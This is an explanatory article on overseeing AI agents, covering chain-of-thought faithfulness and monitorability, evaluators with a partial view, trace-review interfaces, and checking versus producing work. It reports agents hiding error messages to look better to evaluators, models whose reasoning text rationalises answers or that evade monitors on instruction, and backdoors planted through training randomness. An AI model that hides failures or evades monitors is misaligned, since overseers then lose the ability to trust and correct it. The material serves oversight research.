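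Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by tampering with the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model still gets the right answer after someone has put an error into its argument, it probably wasn't relying on that step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models in such experiments could reach correct answers despite the tampering. It also cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models took their answers from superficial cues in the prompt, then used the chain of thought to justify them on other grounds.

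Because critics might call prompts with planted hints artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* used standard test questions without them. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also says yes when asked the reverse. If it gives different arguments each time, it probably built at least one of them to fit the answer. The paper found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

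*Lie to Me* cites a similar result for three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. They were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the researchers tested only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice benchmark. Another experiment it cites suggests that a model's reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. If that holds for agents, the closing message, which the clinic's manager is most likely to read, is less faithful than the reasoning.

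Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that all these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. An inconsistency is good evidence that some reasoning text is unfaithful, but a model that passes could still have reached its answers in a different way than its reasoning text describes.

### Reasoning that a monitor can use

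Researchers call the text an AI shows of its process monitorable if it contains enough to reveal misbehaviour, even if it doesn't fully describe the computation. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. For example, the clinic's agent might accurately describe how it formatted the telephone numbers without mentioning where it got them. The paper also notes that monitorability differs sharply between model families.

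In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, called readable reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its many authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument. Today's models reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for signs that they intend to misbehave. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a model must write out steps to complete the computation, so it has to reveal some of its reasoning. The opportunity is fragile because developers could lose it by changing the rewards used in training, or by adopting latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps without putting them into words.

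The argument from necessity applies only to difficult tasks. A model probably needs to reason in writing to plan a long cyberattack, but it needs hardly any written reasoning to invent a telephone number, so the manager has less reason to expect a trace of the invention.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as calling the drop "substantial", with Astra significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 warning.

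Astra can evade monitors when instructed to, but OpenAI has seen no sign of steganographic reasoning, which would hide one line of thought inside ordinary-looking text about something else. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument from necessity, but many everyday office tasks may need little reasoning.

The cause of the decline is less clear. Forkast, a trade news site, attributes it to recurrent depth, a technique that lets a network pass information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes anything. If Forkast is right, Astra is an early example of the architectural change that the 2025 papers warned about. Forkast also reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request, up from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast presents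 this as an improvement, but it looks more like a drawback for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning to suit an instruction may also be able to shape it to suit a monitor.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes an inexpensive way for developers to track such changes. A language model grades the reasoning text on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning that the answer required). Developers could use these scores to detect reasoning that is turning into gibberish or disappearing. The scores are less suited to detecting a clear justification written to fit an answer, which could score well on both.

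### How training can exploit a partial view

Recorded evidence avoids the problem of unfaithful text, but an agent's actions still affect what there is to record. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when developers train an AI on the judgements of evaluators who see only part of what it does. They assumed that an evaluator sees a log, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever run seems better given that belief.

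Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value the evaluator expects it to have after reading the log. She can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimate and an underestimate:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A policy $\pi$ is a way of acting. Let $J(\pi)$ be its average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value as the evaluator sees it, and $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ its average errors. Lang and colleagues then compare the policy that training selects with the one that is truly best:

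- Deceptive inflation means that the selected policy makes the evaluator overestimate more and also looks better to her.
- Overjustification means that the selected policy makes her underestimate less, but at the cost of a lower true value.

They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and training favours an inferior policy over the best one, the inferior policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy, the gap between apparent and true value is

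$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The selected policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, so the evaluator must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than it does the best one.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can log errors normally or add a few characters to the command that discard any error message. Hiding a failure subtracts another point because the evaluator dislikes it. If the log shows the driver but contains nothing about CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

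Suppose the installation works half the time, and she considers those two explanations of a silent log equally likely. An openly logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and she can see that. A hidden failure is worth −5. But she averages that −5 with the +1 she would give an agent that had stopped after the driver, which makes −2. The hidden failure therefore looks two points better than the open one, although it is one point worse. Including the successful runs, worth 11 points each, gives these averages:

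| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements selects the agent that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points. Moderate suspicion on the evaluator's part would not prevent it. With these values, honest logging would look better to her only if she were more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

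An evaluator's suspicion can also cause problems. Suppose instead that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and that she is 90 per cent sure a silent log hides a failure. The agent should now stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but she values that at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training therefore selects an agent that tries CUDA, even though it will probably fail, to show her that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification. In a related example, the agent fills the log with details the evaluator doesn't want, to show her that it has done the work. So a long, reassuring trace could be a product of training rather than a sign of good work.

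Lang and colleagues used deliberately tiny examples and checked them with a simulated evaluator that follows a formula. They also left out the possibility that the agent tells the evaluator something false. Agents that write their own summaries can do that, so the model understates how much they can mislead an evaluator.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

If developers know what an evaluator believed when she gave her feedback, they may be able to correct for her mistakes. Lang and Forré illustrate this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for hovering there. A developer who knew that the evaluators thought they had seen a grasp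 could credit their approval to grasping instead.

Lang and colleagues represent these beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which gives the probability the evaluator assigns to each possible run after seeing each possible log. Her feedback then reveals $\mathbf{B}G$ instead of the values $G$, and the learner looks for a $G$ that would explain it. Ordinary training chose an inferior policy in four toy cases, and this correction led to the best policy in three of them.

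The exception was the CUDA example with the 50 per cent success rate. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was ready to discard errors, so a learner can infer only the average value of the two possibilities from the feedback. It may therefore overvalue successes with error messages switched off and keep hiding errors. The same ambiguity existed when the installation worked one time in ten, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correction's success in that case to luck. The correction worked for the intended reason in the other two cases.

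Developers would also need to know $\mathbf{B}$, which differs from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in $\mathbf{B}$ cause only small errors in the inferred values, but the proof applies only when the feedback leaves no ambiguity. Few people have a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events.

Lang and Forré find it more realistic that people think in terms of features. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates code that may contain features such as security vulnerabilities and syntax errors. She misses a vulnerability in one sample. As far as she knows, she has never rated vulnerable code, so her ratings are consistent with any opinion about vulnerabilities, including that they are good. An AI trained on these ratings might learn to write code with vulnerabilities. Adding a sample with a vulnerability that she does notice removes the ambiguity,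 even if she still misses the other one.

This works only if developers know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in a piece of code, and what she believes about the samples she sees. Knowing what is really in the code is demanding, because developers would need much of the knowledge that the evaluator lacked. Lang and Forré relax the requirements somewhat by showing that a broader model of her beliefs can replace the exact one, provided it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity. Their paper is theoretical, and they offer a preliminary proposal to build such a model from a large pre-trained AI model.

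### Readings from inside the model

That proposal draws on interpretability research, particularly sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents the activity inside a language model as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can recognise many of these features as concepts. Lang and Forré see this as a translation from the model's concepts into human ones, and they hope that a large model's features are rich enough to include those that matter to an evaluator.

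This information appeals to the clinic's manager because the agent does not write it. If the network represents that it is making up a number, a reading might reveal this even when the summary and the reasoning text both omit it. Such a reading would serve as the honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted in their diamond vault thought experiment.

The label on a feature is still somebody's interpretation. Researchers might label a feature "invented data" because it is active when a model makes things up, then find that it also responds to placeholder numbers in a software manual. The manager would then get false alarms from harmless test entries. And if no feature on the list corresponds to what the agent did, she can't infer anything from the lack of an alert.

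A tool that could read a model's internals and reliably show a customer why an agent acted could also determine whether the agent's reasoning text is faithful. But according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, researchers in 2025 still typically inferred unfaithfulness from contradictions in behaviour because the internal mechanisms were so hard to interpret. For now, readings of the internals are better suited to specialists looking for leads than to a clinic manager who needs a definite answer.

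### People reading traces

Even an accurate display of an AI's process is useful only if people can find the AI's errors in it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its interface shows the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

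In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Among the attempts that finished, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes

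In the one pizza failure, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Most of the aquarium failures had a different cause. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Others had doubts but dismissed them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

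Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter ones. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display explained the answer in prose with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the agent's assumptions and what had to be true for the answer to be correct. Participants reviewed finished tasks and judged whether each answer was right.

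| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each display came with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants' written responses help explain the flowchart's poor result. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still include a badly executed step, which a summary of the sequence hides. But participants also felt lost when a display separated the answer from the process, and they went back to the full trace most often when using the specification display.

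For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it opened the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
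|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Participants caught no more wrong answers with the new interface than without it. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that participants no longer rejected. With the new interface, they caught errors faster, but when they missed one, they were much surer that the answer was right. People who missed an error with the new interface were on average more confident than those who caught one, so they could not rely on their confidence to decide whether to look again.

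With so few participants, these results are tentative. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the effects on accuracy and time include zero, and the one for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

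The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Software that based the ticks on recorded evidence would avoid some of these mistakes. In the pizza task, it could have counted the items in the cart. It would have been less help in the aquarium task, where the agent's estimate of the youth price was recorded but half of the people affected overlooked it.

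Participants also asked to see what the agent had not done, such as sources it hadn't consulted and information it had looked for but not found. One said he could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The clinic's manager has the same difficulty, because the most telling thing about her agent's log is that it shows no comparison with the original records. She would be more likely to notice this if the display listed the checks she expected and marked any missing from the log.

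## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

The clinic's manager can find the invented telephone numbers without following her agent's work. A program can compare the new records with the old ones and list every number that exists only in the new system. She can read a list of twenty in a minute, whereas moving 10,000 records by hand would take weeks.

The generation–verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking that it is right. For people, the difficulty is mostly the time and expertise needed, while for models researchers look at accuracy, since a model may be better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. A wide gap favours the view that a well-designed interface can make up for a misaligned or opaque model, because a user who can check results easily depends less on the model's honesty.

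### Puzzles that are quick to check

Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some work by hand, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses primes with 1,000 digits, where a solution is practically impossible to find but a computer can check it in a split second. If checking is that much easier, he argues, people can tolerate an unreliable AI. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the examples of sudoku, crosswords and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though people can quickly see that it works.

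Computer scientists have a formal version of this intuition. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution that fast. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

We can conclude little from this about tasks in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most requests to an AI have no quick check. Even the website is only partly easy to check. Anybody can see that the photos load, but an expert needs much longer to find out whether private photos stay private.

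Finding an error can also be much quicker than ruling errors out. One comparison can show that a record is wrong, but showing that no record is wrong takes 10,000 comparisons. For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. A customer can avoid this problem by accepting only programs simple enough to check. Interface designers can similarly have an agent deliver its work in a form that is easy to check, like the clinic's list of changes.

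### Leike's case and Wentworth's doubt

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, not only formal ones. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, planned to have AI do alignment research while people judged the results. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes.

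His most precise example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77 per cent of them.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, only that they responded to some of the same things. Leike claims only that the example holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is not the same as writing a correct one.

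John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, he reasons, then delegation is viable in general. He doubts that checking is easy, because he expects many of the ordinary goods in his own house to have flaws that a buyer wouldn't notice.

Hidden flaws don't refute Leike's claim, because a refrigerator with poor insulation is still easier to judge than to build. But a buyer loses money on the flaws she misses, however easy the inspection was. Leike's example of nutritional supplements supports Wentworth here, because shoppers can't test them without a laboratory and the market is full of poor ones. So the two men differ mainly on how many of the tasks people want to give an AI are like supplements rather than smartphones.

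Leike also lists exceptions to his principle. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

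These exceptions are the cases where the model works against its user. Leike's argument therefore gives good support for using checking against honest errors, but much weaker support for using it against the agent that corrupts records on purpose.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, offers a more useful distinction than easy and hard. A bounded check confirms an answer cheaply, without redoing the work. Suppose an AI claims that $v$ is an eigenvector of the matrix $A$, meaning that multiplying $v$ by $A$ only rescales it:

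$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Av=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}=3v$$

A student who has no idea how to find eigenvectors can still do this multiplication and see that the claim is right.

An unbounded check has no such test. If an AI models a growing population with an exponential curve, someone has to judge whether a logistic curve, which levels off, would be more suitable. Osano argues that this judgment takes nearly as much competence as building the model, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. He adds that AI is most useful for open-ended tasks like this one.

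Osano's paper is an argument, not an experiment, but he cites relevant evidence. Selden and Selden found that undergraduates could be poor at judging whether a purported proof was valid, and that they relied on surface features such as its format. In a study by Bastani and colleagues of nearly a thousand secondary school students, those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice but worse in a later exam without it. A tutor that gave hints and withheld answers did not worsen exam results. If the same happens at work, people who delegate a task may slowly lose the skill they need to check it. Osano's advice is to "let verification set the ceiling", so that students delegate only what they can verify themselves.

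A bounded check covers only the specific question being tested. The multiplication above confirms that $v$ is an eigenvector, but it would not reveal that the AI had overlooked another one, $(1,-1)$. In the clinic, checking whether a telephone number changed is bounded, but checking whether the move preserved everything that matters to patients is unbounded, because somebody has to think of issues such as time zones before anyone can test for them.

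Hengyu Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*. A user can compare an AI's claim with the document it cites, but has no source against which to check the AI's judgement in weighing several documents. They propose writing such judgements down as structured records, with evidence and limits of use, which an expert could endorse once for many later users. The expert would still face an unbounded check, but many users would share the result. The proposal comes from a position paper and depends on the records matching what the model does.

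### What models notice but do not mention

Models can also be better at checking answers than at producing them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using models that summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained each model to write a summary, say whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw.

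To compare these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two summaries and then picked the better one in different ways:

- For generation, they made no selection and took the average quality of a summary.
- For discrimination, they took the summary that the model rated as less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, they had the model criticise both summaries and took the one with the less serious flaw, as judged by people.

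If discrimination gives better summaries than generation, the model can recognise better work than it usually writes. If discrimination also beats critique, the model detects flaws that it doesn't explain to people.

Discrimination and critique both beat generation, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. Discrimination beat critique on the summaries and on one type of logic puzzle, but not on addition or reading comprehension. On the summaries, that gap was about the same for small and large models.

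Leike, one of the researchers on the study, later called this difference surprisingly small, though he found it worrying that larger models didn't close it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a careless writer and expect flaws without having found one, so the difference needn't mean that the model is hiding anything. A product could still use that expectation to mark an answer as doubtful, even when the model has no specific criticism.

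The critiques helped people find about 50 per cent more flaws. But people found nothing to criticise in more than 30 per cent of the summaries by the best models, compared with less than 15 per cent of those by the weakest. Saunders and colleagues could not tell how many of the uncriticised summaries really had no flaws, because the task had no objective answer key.

More recent reviews suggest that models are still poor at checking answers when they have no external source to check against. Hengyu Liu and colleagues cite research in which models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without external feedback. They also cite a survey in which models gave ranges that should have contained the true answer 99 per cent of the time but did so only about 65 per cent of the time.

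Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had published. They found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run, and only 38 per cent reported any way of checking that a finding was new. Nine of the systems ran the whole research cycle by themselves. In seven of those, the only feedback was a mechanical re-run, and the only one with external validation was built before language-model agents existed. Ding and colleagues treat these rates as indications of a direction, since their coders agreed less about novelty and autonomy than about released files.

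### When delegating pays

Whether a user should delegate a task depends on more than how quickly she can check it. Delegating saves time on average if

$$V + e\,d\,R + e\,(1-d)\,L < D,$$

where $V$ is the time spent checking, $e$ is the chance that the AI's work contains a serious error, and $d$ is the chance that the check catches it. $R$ is the time needed to repair an error she catches, $L$ is the loss from one she misses, converted into hours, and $D$ is the time it would take to do the task herself.

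Suppose the task would take her 8 hours and checking the AI's answer would take 1. The AI makes a serious error one time in five, repairing an error takes 4 hours, and missing one is as bad as losing 100 hours.

| Share of errors caught | Checking | Repairs | Missed errors | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

In both rows, checking is eight times as fast as doing the work, but delegation is worthwhile only in the second. With these invented numbers, she has to catch at least 68 per cent of errors for delegation to be worthwhile. If the loss from a missed error were ten times as large, she would have to catch 97 per cent.

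The comparison is slightly biased against the AI, because people make mistakes too. If she would make an equally serious error one time in twenty and never notice it, doing the task herself would effectively take her 13 hours, and she would need to catch only 42 per cent of the AI's errors.

Designers can use this calculation to decide what to improve. An interface that cuts the check from an hour to 15 minutes saves 45 minutes, while one that raises the share of errors caught from 25 to 75 per cent saves 9.6 hours. The annotated trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built improved speed more than the number of errors caught, and speed is the less valuable improvement when missed errors waste a lot of time.

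The formula also treats the error rate, the catch rate and the loss as independent properties of the task. But they are connected when the agent is misaligned, because it can choose errors that are hard to catch and cause large losses.

### Sampling the clinic's records

The manager's spot checks are bad at finding errors this rare even if reviewers recognise every bad record they see, and worse if they don't. The chance that a random sample of $n$ records turns up at least one of the twenty is about

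$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{10{,}000}\,q\right)^{20},$$

where $q$ is the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad record when looking at it. If reviewers never miss one, a sample of 200 gives her a 33 per cent chance, and a sample of 1,500 gives her about 96 per cent. If they recognise only 60 per cent of the bad records they see, the larger sample gives her 85 per cent.

At a minute per record, the larger sample takes 25 hours to review. It would contain about three of the twenty bad records, and reviewers would recognise about two of them. If both were dates with the day and month reversed, that would suggest a pattern, and a program could then search for the rest. She could conclude only that there are probably more if the two errors were unrelated.

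If the manager draws a random sample herself instead of letting the agent pick one, and the agent can't predict the draw, it can't steer her away from the records it corrupted. It can only make them look more ordinary, which lowers $q$. For anything a program can compare, she should have it compare all 10,000 records and save her reviewers for questions that need judgement.

### More work than people can read

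Organisations also have to compare how fast AI produces work with how fast people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging it into the product.

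By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. There were also more active developers, so the company's total pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
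| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number without any human comment about quadrupled, so reviewers were falling behind even though they were doing more work.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not go up. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a problem before undoing it, so these measures would not detect a backdoor that nobody had found. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, because it had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

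Human reviewers at this company scrutinised AI-written code at least as closely as other code. Allowing for size, author and month, AI-written code took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging, and drew slightly more comments. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did.

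*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per line on changes with signs of AI use as they had on code in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on changes without such signs. The decline in the second group could mean that reviewers were stretched everywhere, or that much of that code also came from AI, which often leaves no trace. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight well before its difficulty does.

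### Asking people to explain the work

As a remedy, they propose a comprehension audit, in which independent experts pick a piece of research or engineering at an AI company and question the staff responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff get short notice and may not use AI to produce their answers. Together, they have to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions, but not why a neural network behaves as it does.

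The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company has to pause the release of everything that depends on the work until somebody understands it. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. A fail must not affect anyone's performance review, or staff may hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits are needed for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If staff understand all but a quarter of the work, 17 audits are enough. If they understand all but a twentieth, it takes 90. At the error rate in the clinic's records, 0.2 per cent, it takes about 2,300. Audits can therefore reveal that a company is losing track of its own work, but they are a poor way to find one sabotaged component unless auditors have some clue where to look.

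An audit also shows only that somebody understands the work, not that the work is right. An engineer may explain a design perfectly and still have missed a few bad lines. But an unbounded check requires that understanding, so a company that passes its audits at least has people who could do one. No AI company has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues also concede that few qualified auditors exist, and that most of them rely on the companies' goodwill for access.

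### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check any volume of proofs. It is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. Ding and colleagues describe it as a sound and deterministic verifier, so the result doesn't depend on a model's assessment or on how patiently a person reads the proof. A persuasive but invalid argument fails, whether the model that wrote it was mistaken or dishonest.

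In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. For results with Lean proofs, mathematicians don't have to trust the model about the steps, but they must still check that the formal statement is the one they care about.

That can go wrong in small ways. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a booking system never gives out more appointments than the clinic has. An AI writes this as "slots minus bookings is never below zero", using Lean's natural numbers, and Lean accepts the proof. But subtraction on those numbers stops at zero, so ten slots minus twelve bookings is 0. The statement is therefore true of every booking system, including one that overbooks.

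Deciding whether a formal statement matches what somebody meant is an unbounded check. For a theorem, this usually takes much less work than reading the proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof hundreds of pages. The difference is smaller for software, since a full description of what a program should do can take as long to write as the program. If nobody at the clinic had thought of the patients abroad, the description would leave them out, and the agent could still prove that it had moved every record correctly according to that description.

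## How well people catch AI errors, with and without AI help

Most of what people ask an AI to produce has no checker as reliable as the proof checker Lean. A wrong date in a travel plan or a false sentence in a summary stays in unless a reader notices it.

### What people do unprompted

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, in which 70 per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer when asked whether they check its output, 75 per cent said they check at least sometimes, but only 13 per cent said they always do.

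A quarter said they compare the answer with another source, such as a search engine. Another 11 per cent said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this second habit misses plausible errors. The clinic's invented telephone numbers, for example, would look like real ones.

When people didn't check the AI's output, they often said that they trusted the AI, that the task was unimportant, or that checking would defeat the purpose. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew.

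These answers may overstate how often people check, since people may report what they think they should do. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) looked instead at 153 first-hand accounts posted on Reddit by people who had used AI for real legal problems. A minority described checking the advice before acting on it, for instance by comparing several models or asking other users to criticise it. Far more didn't mention checking. The accounts probably understate how often people check, because someone describing a legal dispute has no particular reason to mention it. Neither study measured whether people's checks found errors.

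### When a person and an AI do better together

Experiments with known errors can measure how well people catch AI mistakes. Many test for complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together judge more accurately than either does alone.

The usual baseline is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as finding that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. People add more when they are better at the task than the AI or when the AI does only part of it, and find it harder to add anything when the AI is better.

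That is discouraging, because AI is now often more accurate than a typical reviewer. A less accurate reviewer can still help if she makes different mistakes from the AI and someone can tell which of them to believe on each question.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well people catch AI errors, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Careful raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They also recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in studies, and let them do their own research online.

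The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 per cent or less, the researchers used the human raters' majority verdict instead. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority 71.3 per cent.

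| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The combination did better than both the AI and the people, a result called complementarity. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the combination might do slightly less well on new ones.

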